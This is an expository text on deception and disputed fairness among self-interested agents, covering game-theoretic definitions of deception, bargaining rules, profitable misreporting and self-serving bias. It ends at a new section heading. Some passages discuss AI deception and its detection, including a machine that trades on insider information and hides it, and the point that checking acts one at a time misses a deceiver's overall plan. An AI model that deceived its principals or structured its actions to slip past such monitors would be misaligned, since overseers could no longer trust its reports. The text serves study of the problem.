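# Deception and disputed fairness among agents that do not intend to cooperate

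## Agents, games, deception and four rules of fairness

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, called agents, whose results depend on one another's choices. Agents can be people, firms, robots or computer programs. Examples include drivers at a crossing, bidders at an auction and trading bots in a market. Economists and mathematicians call the study of such systems game theory. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s, when they began to write programs that had to share tasks and resources with other programs.

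If every agent wants the others to succeed (computer scientists call this the benevolent agent assumption), the designer of a system has little to worry about beyond coordination. But some agents mislead others because they can gain a good deal from another agent's false belief. Other agents are honest but have different ideas of a fair outcome, and each argues for the one that benefits it. Both problems arise in law enforcement, where offenders have every reason to make the police guess wrong about them, and people who agree that policing should be fair disagree about what fairness demands.

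### Payoffs, equilibrium and agreement

A description of a game lists the agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect either keeps silent (cooperates with the other suspect) or testifies (defects). If both keep silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both testify, each gets 1. If only one testifies, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Testifying always gives a suspect a higher payoff, 5 instead of 3 if the partner keeps silent and 1 instead of 0 if the partner testifies. So both testify and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept silent.

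A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to testify. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. The dilemma arises because mutual silence is Pareto-optimal but the equilibrium is not. The lopsided outcome (5, 0) is also Pareto-optimal, so a Pareto-optimal outcome is not necessarily fair.

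The suspects agree on what cooperating would mean. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such games from bargaining problems, in which several Pareto-optimal agreements exist and the agents prefer different ones. A seller who would accept 4,000 euros for a car and a buyer who would pay 6,000 both gain from any price in between, but the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money, and their payoffs in that case are called the disagreement point.

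### Benevolent, self-interested and adversarial agents

A benevolent agent has the same goals as the others, or goals that do not conflict with theirs, and so helps them. A self-interested agent pursues its own goals and helps others only when doing so serves them. An adversarial agent gains by harming other agents or by breaking the rules of the system.

Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish self-interest from hostility by comparing what an action does for the agent with what it does to the sum of everyone's payoffs. A cooperative action maximizes the sum, while a self-interested action maximizes the agent's own payoff, whatever happens to the sum. An action is adversarial if the agent had an alternative that would have left the sum much higher and its own payoff the same or only slightly lower. They took the idea partly from Gary Becker's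 economics of crime, in which the offender gains less than society loses. For example, a thief might smash a 400-euro car window to take a 50-euro radio.

By this measure, how adversarial defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what the partner does. If the partner stays silent, a suspect who testifies gains 2 and the sum falls by only 1, from 6 to 5, which is plain self-interest. If the partner also testifies, the same choice gains the suspect 1 and lowers the sum by 3, from 5 to 2, which is much closer to adversarial even though the suspect's motive is the same.

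Rehák and colleagues add two refinements that matter for policing. An adversary is rational if the harmful action is also the best one for the adversary, and irrational if the action brings a loss to everyone, as with a vandal who gains nothing. A penalty can deter a thief by making theft unprofitable, but it is much less likely to deter someone who already acts at a loss. Rehák and colleagues also call an action intentionally adversarial only if the agent knew that a less harmful alternative existed. Two warehouse robots that block each other because each takes the shortest route cause harm without this knowledge.

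The robots come from *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2025), which also gives a necessary condition for intentional help or harm. The two agents must share some situations whose outcomes affect the rewards of both. If their goals never overlap, neither has a reason to help or sabotage the other. Overlapping goals alone don't determine whether the agents will help or harm each other.

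### True messages from enemies, false ones from friends

Agents often tell each other what they plan to do. It is tempting to treat a true message as a sign of good will and a false one as a sign of hostility, but Ružejnikov and Guy find an example for each of the four combinations:

| | Cooperative intent | Adversarial intent |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful message | A self-driving car at a crossing announces that it will yield, and yields. | A trading bot announces that it will undercut its competitors' prices, and does so to cut their profits. |
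| Deceptive message | In a strategy game, faction A threatens faction B in public while secretly working with B, so that faction C prepares for the wrong conflict. | An exploring robot falsely claims that it will cover a high-value area. A second robot believes it and goes to a poorer one, and the high-value area stays unexplored. |

A filter that rejected false messages would stop the exploring robot but not the trading bot, and it would break up the alliance between A and B.

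The alliance is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because A's intent is cooperative toward B but not toward faction C, which is the target of an attack. Whether a message is honest can also depend on the listener. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) gives an example in which Moritz, Kin and Bella go climbing together, and Bella always arrives fifteen minutes late. Moritz tells them both to meet at 16.15. Kin has discussed the problem with Moritz and understands that he means 16.30, so the message is honest toward Kin but dishonest toward Bella.

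### What counts as deception

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false, regardless of its effect on the audience. An agent deceives by sending a message that leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A lie that everybody sees through therefore deceives nobody, while a true statement can deceive. For example, when St Athanasius's persecutors, rowing in the opposite direction, asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he truthfully answered "Not far away" and rowed on.

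Most accounts agree that to deceive is to cause another agent to believe something false in order to change what it does. They disagree about what "in order to" requires. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view in philosophy requires an intention to produce the false belief, which excludes accidents. This requirement is hard to apply to software because nobody can ask a program what it intended.

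Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep belief and intention but define both by what the agent does and would have done. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. An agent intends an effect if it chose as it did in order to cause that effect. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a practical form of the test for intention, in which an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. Under these definitions, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition when S intends to bring about T's decision, the proposition is false, T believes it, and S does not.

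The main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees this and then attacks or holds off. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. The signaller scores 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. Since both types defend, the target learns nothing from seeing a defence and does best to assume the signaller is strong, which is right nine times in ten.

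A weak signaller that defends meets the tests for deception. The target acts as if it knew the signaller to be strong, and would have attacked had it known the truth, so it has a false belief. The signaller defends because this prevents the attack; if the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat. The signaller also does not believe itself strong, which Ward and colleagues infer from the fact that it acts the same way whether it is strong or weak. By the same reasoning, a signaller that is strong, and has observed that it is, does not believe it, which is an awkward result of the behavioural reading of belief. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

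The definition excludes honest mistakes from deception. A submarine that reports the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel may give another submarine a false belief, but it does not intend to. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in intends the player to believe the call, but the umpire believes it too.

Other researchers drop intention from the definition. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) borrow from the study of animal signals and call a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions: the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes, and the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own. This definition still depends on belief, and its last condition has an odd consequence. Suppose a driver thinks a road is clear but tells a rival it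 is blocked so as to have it to himself, and the road turns out to be blocked. The driver has deceived the rival by this definition, but not by that of Ward and colleagues, because the rival's belief is true.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had earlier gone further by also doing without explicit beliefs. Roughly, they say a signaller has an incentive to deceive if letting the target see the hidden fact would remove the signaller's influence over the target and change how the target acts. This test covers omissions as well as false statements, and even an agent that keeps the target from information the agent itself lacks. They think this demanding standard suits safety-critical systems.

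In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to judging deception by outputs, using the example of a machine that tosses two coins. One coin decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the machine trades and conceals, and anyone who looks only at those runs will think it is deceptive. Yet nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on the user. Loading the coins would make the pattern more common but no more deceptive.

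The objection works against definitions that judge single outputs, but much less well against the survey. Chen and colleagues look for evidence that a false signal becomes more likely as it benefits the sender more, that it recurs in similar situations, and that it changes what the receiver does. The coin machine fails the first test because it conceals just as often when it has nothing to hide. Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison, between denying a trade that took place and admitting one that did not. If an agent favours falsehood only when this protects its gains, that is evidence that the gains are the reason.

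At that point the two camps are close together, because a test for whether falsehoods track their rewards is very nearly a test for intention in the sense of Ward and colleagues. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that modelling an agent as strategically deceptive already means describing its beliefs and aims, so an account without such terms can hardly discuss strategic deception. The paper adopts a pragmatic criterion, by which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does.

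Different tasks call for different definitions of deception. Someone who wants to limit the damage from false messages can count the messages and their effects, but someone who has to predict what an agent will do under new rules, or decide whether to punish it, needs to know the purpose of the deception.

### Cooperative steps in a deceptive plan

All these definitions are easiest to apply to one message at a time, and a patient deceiver can make every message look good. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an act as honest toward someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. They describe Malevolent Melanie, who intends to steal all her victim's money. She wins the victim's trust by helping where help is needed and cooperating in conversation, and each of these acts, taken alone, is a reason to trust her.

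Their solution comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that one act can fall under several descriptions. A man moving a pump handle is pumping water, and if he knows the water is poisoned, he is also poisoning the household. Melanie is helping her victim and also deceiving the victim into thinking she is trustworthy. She would give the second description herself if she had to explain her kindness, and under that description her help is a reason to distrust her.

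In a stranger case, a detective named Snooper Cooper wants secret information from a flat-earth society. The society tests new members with a very accurate lie detector, and Cooper cannot lie, so he takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat. He sincerely affirms that it is, passes the test, hears the secret and recovers his old beliefs on the way out. The deception is in the plan he made before taking the pill, since he had no intention to deceive when he spoke.

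An agent with a hostile plan can still do some things honestly. Suppose a murderer is at the door, and the person inside, who is a hopeless liar, answers truthfully while intending to run. The truthful answers do nothing to help the escape, so Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count them as honest. The test is whether the cooperative act is a means to the deceptive end. A monitor that checks acts one by one cannot determine this, and it would pass both Melanie and Cooper.

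Deception does not always break the rules either. A poker player who bluffs is playing the game as intended, while one who stacks the deck is cheating. An agent can therefore be deceptive without being adversarial. The bot that announces its price cuts is an example of the reverse.

### Four rules for dividing the gains

Agents who never mislead one another still have to choose among agreements. A fairness rule is a principle that picks one agreement out of all the possible ones. The technical literature speaks of welfare functions or bargaining solutions. Write u1 and u2 for the two agents' gains, meaning what each gets from an agreement minus what it would get at the disagreement point. Four rules dominate the literature:

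- The utilitarian rule picks the largest sum, u1 + u2.
- The egalitarian rule picks the largest minimum, min(u1, u2), so that the agent who gains less gains as much as possible.
- The Nash rule picks the largest product, u1 × u2.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps gains in proportion to each side's best possible gain. If a1 and a2 are the most that each agent could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point, it picks the highest gains for which u1/u2 = a1/a2.

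An example shows how much they can differ. Let the possible gains satisfy u1 + 2·u2 ≤ 12, u1 ≤ 8 and u2 ≤ 6, with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Along the frontier u1 + 2·u2 = 12, agent 1 loses two units for every unit that agent 2 gains.

The utilitarian rule therefore shifts gains to agent 1 until agent 1 reaches its ceiling of 8, which leaves 2 for agent 2. Under the egalitarian rule, both gains equal t, so 3t = 12 and each agent gets 4. For the Nash rule, substituting u1 = 12 − 2·u2 turns the product of the gains into 12·u2 − 2·u2², which peaks at u2 = 3, so u1 = 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction s of its best possible gain, which is 8 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. Then 8s + 12s = 12, so s = 0.6 and the gains are 4.8 and 3.6.

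| Rule | Agreement (u1, u2) | Sum | Smaller gain | Product | Share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (8, 2) | 10 | 2 | 16 | 100% and 33% |
| Nash | (6, 3) | 9 | 3 | 18 | 75% and 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.8, 3.6) | 8.4 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 60% and 60% |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 50% and 67% |

All four agreements are Pareto-optimal. All four rules are also impartial, which means that if the agents swap positions, their gains swap too. Agent 1 ranks the agreements from best to worst in the order of the table, and agent 2 ranks them in the reverse order.

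Agent 1 can argue that any agreement other than (8, 2) reduces their total gain. Agent 2 can reply that they made the agreement possible together and should gain equally from it. Both arguments assume that one agent's units of gain can be compared with the other's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks what sense it makes to add "apples to oranges" if the numbers only record each agent's own preferences. If agent 2's gains are measured in units half as large, all its numbers double, and the egalitarian rule picks what was (6, 3) on the old scale instead of (4, 4). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements do not change.

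The argument in Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, relies on that indifference to units. In the half-size units, the frontier becomes u1 + u2 = 12. Without agent 1's ceiling, the possible gains would form a symmetrical triangle, and two equally skilled bargainers in a symmetrical position should gain equally, so they would settle on (6, 6). The ceiling removes only agreements that they would have passed over, so they should still settle on (6, 6), which is (6, 3) in the original units. Nash proved that no other rule satisfies these conditions in every problem.

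One can dispute the step in which the ceiling returns. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives another rule from different axioms, and under that rule the options that nobody takes still affect the agreement. If agent 1's ceiling drops from 8 to 6, the Nash agreement stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement moves from (4.8, 3.6) to (4, 4) because the most agent 1 could get is now lower.

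Agent 2 has a further argument for equal gains. Suppose that agent 1's ceiling rises from 4 to 8 and nothing else changes. Agent 2 still gets 4 under the egalitarian rule, but loses from agent 1's new opportunity under the other three, dropping from 4 to 2 under the utilitarian rule, from 4 to 3 under the Nash rule, and from 4.5 to 3.6 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Stastny and colleagues list protection against such losses as a property of both the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but this example shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has only a weaker form of it, which protects the agent whose opportunities have grown.

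Having several respectable rules also makes complaints easy to dismiss. Suppose that (6, 3) is proposed and agent 2 objects that 3 is too little. Agent 1 can answer, as Rachmilevitch describes, that the utilitarian rule is also legitimate and would have given agent 2 only 2. If agent 1 complains about getting 6, agent 2 can cite the egalitarian rule, which would have given agent 1 only 4. Every agreement on the frontier between (8, 2) and (4, 4) can be defended against both complaints in this way. Rachmilevitch proves that, for two agents, the range narrows if the rule must ignore units, respond smoothly to small changes in the problem, and never give an agent less than the worst of the utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-sacrifice rules would. Any such rule guarantees each agent at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky gains. In the example, this narrows agent 1's range from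 4–8 to 4.8–6, which still leaves room for dispute.

Impartiality does exclude some demands. If the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second agent would prefer the latter, but Stastny and colleagues note that no impartial rule would select it, because the total is lower, the inequality greater and the worse-off agent much worse off. They use the term "normative disagreement" for the remaining conflicts, in which agents follow different rules that are each defensible.

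All these calculations assume that the numbers are correct. Nash explicitly assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Real bargainers mostly have to rely on what they tell each other about their preferences, and each of the four rules rewards a different kind of lie.

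## How bargainers profit from lies and from fairness claims, 1950–2000

Suppose the two agents in the last example give their figures to a mediator, who cannot check them and applies one of the four rules. The possible gains still satisfy u1 + 2·u2 ≤ 12, u1 ≤ 8 and u2 ≤ 6, and neither agent gains anything without an agreement. Under every rule, at least one agent can gain more by lying if the other is honest.

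### A profitable lie under each rule

The egalitarian rule favours whoever seems to gain less, so an agent can profit by understating its gains. Honest reports lead to (4, 4). If agent 1 reports only half its gains, the mediator chooses (6, 3), where u1/2 equals u2, and agent 1 gets 6 instead of 4. By reporting a quarter of its gains, it could get its maximum of 8.

The utilitarian rule rewards exaggeration. Agent 2 gains one unit for every two that agent 1 loses, so honest reports lead to (8, 2). If agent 2 triples its reported gains, it appears to gain three units for every two that agent 1 loses. The mediator then moves the outcome to (0, 6), and agent 2 gets 6 instead of 2.

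Both lies change the scale of an agent's numbers, which does not affect the outcome under the other two rules. If agent 1 doubles its reported gains, the product u1 × u2 doubles for every possible agreement, so the Nash rule still picks (6, 3). Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, doubling agent 1's gains also doubles its best possible gain, so the fraction that the rule equalizes stays the same.

An agent can gain by lying under either rule. Under the Nash rule, agent 1 can invent a fallback, such as a rival offer worth 4. The mediator then counts only what agent 1 gets above 4 and maximizes (u1 − 4) × u2. Along the frontier this equals 8·u2 − 2·u2², which peaks at u2 = 2, so agent 1 gets 8 instead of 6. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, agent 1 can hide the fact that it cannot gain more than 8. Its best possible gain then appears to be 12, while agent 2's is still 6. The mediator divides the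 gains in the ratio 12 to 6 and chooses (6, 3), so agent 1 gets 6 instead of 4.8.

If both agents halve the gains they report under the egalitarian rule, they end up back at (4, 4), and if both triple them under the utilitarian rule, they return to (8, 2). Each then has a reason to lie more than the other. Invented fallbacks are more dangerous because they can prevent a deal. If agent 1 claims a fallback of 4 and agent 2 claims one of 5, an agreement would have to satisfy 4 + 2·5 ≤ 12, which is impossible, so both agents would get nothing.

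### Hiding a fear of risk

Even when an agent can't gain by rescaling the utilities it reports, it can gain by misrepresenting its attitude to risk. Nash's utilities reflect this attitude because they are derived from choices between gambles. Suppose two agents divide 100 euros. Agent 1 values every euro equally, while agent 2 is risk-averse and would take a sure 50 euros over an even chance of 100. Agent 2's utility is the square root of the money it receives. If agent 1 gets x euros, the Nash rule maximizes x × √(100 − x), which gives agent 1 about 67 euros and agent 2 about 33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give agent 2 about 38. If agent 2 pretends to value every euro equally, both rules give it 50.

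Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this kind of lie for agents dividing a single good. Under the Nash rule, each agent does best by claiming the least risk-averse preferences the mediator will accept, whatever the other agent reports. If the mediator rejects only risk-loving preferences, both agents claim to value every unit equally, and each gets half of the good. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on the agents' true preferences, although Nash designed his rule to respond to them.

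The result depends on there being only one good. Everyone prefers more of it to less, so an agent can lie only about how strong that preference is. With several goods, an agent can also lie about which ones it wants. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, modelled this as a game in which agents choose which preferences to report.

### What no bargaining procedure can achieve

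A better procedure might remove the reward for lying. Economists use the term "mechanism" for the rules under which agents make offers, report information and receive outcomes. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no agent gains by reporting false information.

In 1972, Leonid Hurwicz studied exchange among a few traders whose preferences are private. He showed that if a mechanism always leads to a Pareto-optimal exchange and never leaves a trader worse off than without trade, some trader will sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. In a related result from 1961, William Vickrey showed that no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty the best policy whatever the others do, always lead to an efficient outcome, and manage without an outside subsidy.

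Both results require honesty to be each agent's best choice even when others lie. A weaker requirement is that honesty be the best choice on average when the others are also honest. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found efficient mechanisms that meet it without a subsidy, but some agents could expect to lose by taking part, so someone must have the power to compel them.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who wants it, where each knows only their own valuation and is free to walk away. Efficiency requires that they trade exactly when the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no incentive-compatible mechanism can achieve this without a subsidy. The proof assumes that the two valuations are independent, that they can fall anywhere within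 two overlapping ranges, and that both traders care only about their average gain.

The theorem applies to haggling, sealed bids and every other procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a mediator could ask the traders for their true valuations and play their equilibrium strategies for them, with the same result. A trader who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. Every procedure therefore has an honest equivalent, so if no honest procedure is efficient, no procedure is.

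In the car example from the last section, the seller would accept 4,000 euros and the buyer would pay 6,000. To keep the buyer honest, the mediator must charge a price that the buyer can't lower by reporting a lower valuation. The buyer therefore pays 4,000 euros, the lowest report that would still get them the car. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive 6,000, the highest report at which the car would still have sold. This leaves the mediator 2,000 euros short, which is the entire gain from the trade. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10,000 euros, the smallest sufficient subsidy averages 1,667 euros, by the formula in Myerson and Satterthwaite's paper. This is also the average gain from efficient trade, so paying the subsidy just to secure the gain would be pointless.

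Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for these valuations leads to a sale only if the buyer values the car at least 2,500 euros more than the seller does. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game with this result. The buyer and seller each name a price in secret, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of its valuation plus 2,500 euros, and the buyer offers two thirds of its valuation plus 833 euros. For the car, the seller asks 5,167 and the buyer offers 4,833, so they don't trade. Over all possible valuations, these asks and offers block 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only about 16% of the total gains are lost because the blocked trades are those with the smallest gains.

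A fixed price removes the reason to lie, because neither trader's report can change it. The car would sell at a fixed price of 5,000 euros. But a fixed price also prevents trade whenever both valuations are above it or both are below it, and in this example it loses 25% of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half if the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

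The impossibility also disappears in some cases that break its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because the only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that an extra euro is worth the same to a trader regardless of how much money it has and whether it owns the object. They found that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility doesn't depend too strongly on their private information.

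### What a costless message can convey

Most of what bargainers tell each other commits them to nothing, unlike a sealed bid, which a buyer may have to pay. Economists call such non-binding messages cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things.

Suppose a local official knows how much a bridge should cost, while the treasury knows only that any figure from 0 to 100 million euros is equally likely. The treasury wants to spend the right amount, and the official wants to spend 5 million more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount it wants.

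If the treasury believed exact figures, an official who knew the right amount was 40 million would report 45 million. If the treasury subtracted 5 million from every report, the official would report 50 million. The treasury therefore can't rely on exact reports, though it can rely on vague ones. In equilibrium, the official reports only which of a few ranges contains the right amount, and the treasury spends the midpoint of that range.

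The ranges must be unequal. An official whose figure lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must have no reason to prefer either, so the amount the official wants must lie halfway between their midpoints. Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the official's bias. With a bias of 5 million, three ranges can be 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3 million wide, which adds up to 100 million. A fourth range would not fit, because the increases alone would take up 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 million.

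| Official's bias | Most ranges possible | The ranges, in millions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 | from 2.3 wide at the bottom to 26.3 wide at the top |
| 5 million | 3 | 0–13.3, 13.3–46.7, 46.7–100 |
| 10 million | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 million or more | 1 | 0–100, so the message conveys nothing |

The official's messages deceive nobody, because the treasury allows for the official's bias when interpreting them. The bias doesn't get the official more money, because the treasury still spends the right amount on average. Both sides are worse off because the messages are imprecise. An official who could make a binding promise to report the exact figure would be better off doing so.

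These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to make the messages informative (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*). This "babbling" can happen even if the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. The original proof that informative equilibria exist contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected it and confirmed the theorem.

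The official can convey something because an official with a cheap bridge doesn't want the treasury to spend 100 million on it. Cheap talk conveys nothing if all senders want the receiver to do the same thing. Job applicants, for example, all want a high wage, so they would all send whatever message led to the highest one. A claimed fallback under the Nash rule has the same weakness, because an agent without a rival offer wants the mediator to believe it has one just as much as an agent that does.

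Evidence can solve this problem when agents can prove their claims and everyone agrees on which facts are better, as Sobel describes. The agent with the best rival offer shows it. The agent with the second-best offer then has to show that one too, or the mediator will assume something worse, and so on until the mediator takes silence to mean that an agent has no offer. But some claims are hard to prove. A pianist can prove her skill by playing well, but can't prove that she is no better than she sounds, since she could be playing badly on purpose. An agent who really gains little from an agreement has the same difficulty under the egalitarian rule.

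### Holding out for a fair share

An agent can also refuse every agreement except the one it calls fair. Suppose agent 1 insists on the utilitarian agreement, (8, 2), and agent 2 insists on the egalitarian one, (4, 4). Agent 1 would rather get 4 than nothing, and agent 2 would rather get 2 than nothing. If each knew this about the other, neither refusal would be very convincing.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) allows for a small chance that a bargainer is obstinate, which means always demanding the same share, accepting any offer that gives at least that much and rejecting all others. Abreu and Gul call this type irrational, but someone who sincerely follows a fairness rule and will not compromise would behave the same way.

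Even a small chance that a bargainer is obstinate gives flexible bargainers a reason to pretend that they are too. Once one bargainer has revealed that it is flexible, the other only has to keep appearing obstinate and wait, because the flexible one gains nothing from delay and gives in. Levin (2006) explains in *Bargaining and Reputation*, his notes on the model, that showing flexibility essentially means admitting defeat, so neither side wants to do it first.

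The result is a war of attrition. Suppose that each week of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 5%. If agent 1 waits a week before giving in, it loses 5% of 4, or 0.2. If agent 2 gives in during that week, agent 1 gets 8 instead of 4. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if agent 2 gives in with a probability of at least 5% a week, because 5% of the extra 4 is 0.2. Agent 2 loses 5% of 2, or 0.1, by waiting a week and gains an extra 2 if agent 1 gives in, so it also needs a probability of at least 5%. In equilibrium, each gives in at exactly this rate, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

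If each agent has a 10% chance of being obstinate, the flexible ones will all have given in after about 46 weeks. Half the disputes last longer than seven weeks. In 1% of cases both agents are obstinate and never agree. A flexible agent gets no more on average than it would by giving in on the first day, so agent 1 can expect 4 and agent 2 can expect 2. Their total is 6, although either proposal would have given them at least 8 together. Abreu and Gul find the same kind of waste when two equally placed bargainers divide a fixed sum. If both demand 60% of it, a flexible bargainer can expect only 40%, and delay destroys more than a fifth of the sum.

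A reputation for sincerity changes who bears the loss, and it benefits an agent whether or not the agent is sincere. Suppose agent 2 thinks there is a 20% chance that agent 1 is obstinate, while agent 1 still puts agent 2's chance at 10%. If each gives in at a rate of 5% a week, a flexible agent 1 would certainly have given in by week 32, when agent 2 could still be pretending. But a flexible agent 2 would give in at once if it knew that agent 1 never would. Both pretences must therefore end at the same time, which requires agent 2 to give in immediately in half of all cases. This raises agent 1's expected gain from 4 to 6, while agent 2 still expects 2.

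Patience also strengthens a bargainer, but demanding more weakens the bargainer because it leaves the opponent with less to lose by waiting. Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become extremely rare. In that case, if the obstinate types make many different demands, each side's share depends only on patience, and two equally patient bargainers split the sum equally.

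Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in *Bargaining and reputation* by introducing obstinate bargainers into a laboratory experiment. The human participants copied these bargainers' demands, as the theory predicts.

### Sincere but self-serving claims

The model takes the chance of obstinacy as given. In experiments on fairness, people often sincerely disagree about what is fair, and they tend to believe in whichever standard benefits them.

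In a 1979 study, David Messick and Keith Sentis asked participants to name fair pay for ten hours of work when another person had worked seven hours for 25 dollars. Those who had worked the ten hours themselves named 35.24 dollars on average, close to the 35.71 dollars that equal hourly pay would give. Those who had worked the seven hours named an average of 30.29 dollars, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay of 25 dollars.

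In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) looked for the same bias in bargaining where failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. The negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome again favoured their own side. But in such negotiations, it is hard to tell a biased belief from a tactical claim.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, got around this problem by rewarding accuracy. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a 100,000-dollar lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and knew that a judge had already decided the case on that material. Before negotiating, each said what a fair settlement would be and guessed how much the judge had awarded. A guess close to the true figure,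 30,560 dollars, earned a reward, so a student had nothing to gain by guessing dishonestly.

The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each side 5,000 dollars in legal fees. If they did not settle, the judge's award applied. The results counted toward the students' grades. Before making their guesses, half the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

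| | No extra task (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the extra task, the plaintiffs expected a far larger award from the judge than the defendants did, even though both had read the same pages and wanted to guess correctly. Across the whole experiment, the two sides' guesses differed by an average of 6,562 dollars in pairs that settled and 41,800 dollars in pairs that did not.

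The sample was small, and only ten pairs failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that students in a negotiation class may also have taken the instruction to think about their weaknesses as a hint to compromise. But their conclusion doesn't depend on this experiment alone. In a 1995 experiment with Colin Camerer, they had found that bargainers were more likely to reach an impasse if they knew which side they were on when they read the case. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely the same results. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein conclude from their own experiments that the bias arises because people give more weight to evidence that supports their side. They also report signs of it among experienced negotiators in contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards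 in Pennsylvania, but this evidence is weaker because real negotiators may have tactical reasons for what they tell researchers.

A plaintiff who sincerely overestimates a claim isn't lying. Neither penalties for false statements nor an assurance that the other side is honest would change what the plaintiff believes. When Babcock and colleagues told bargainers about this bias in earlier work, it stayed as large as before and no more of them settled. The bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

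## From benevolent agents to lying postmen, 1984–1998

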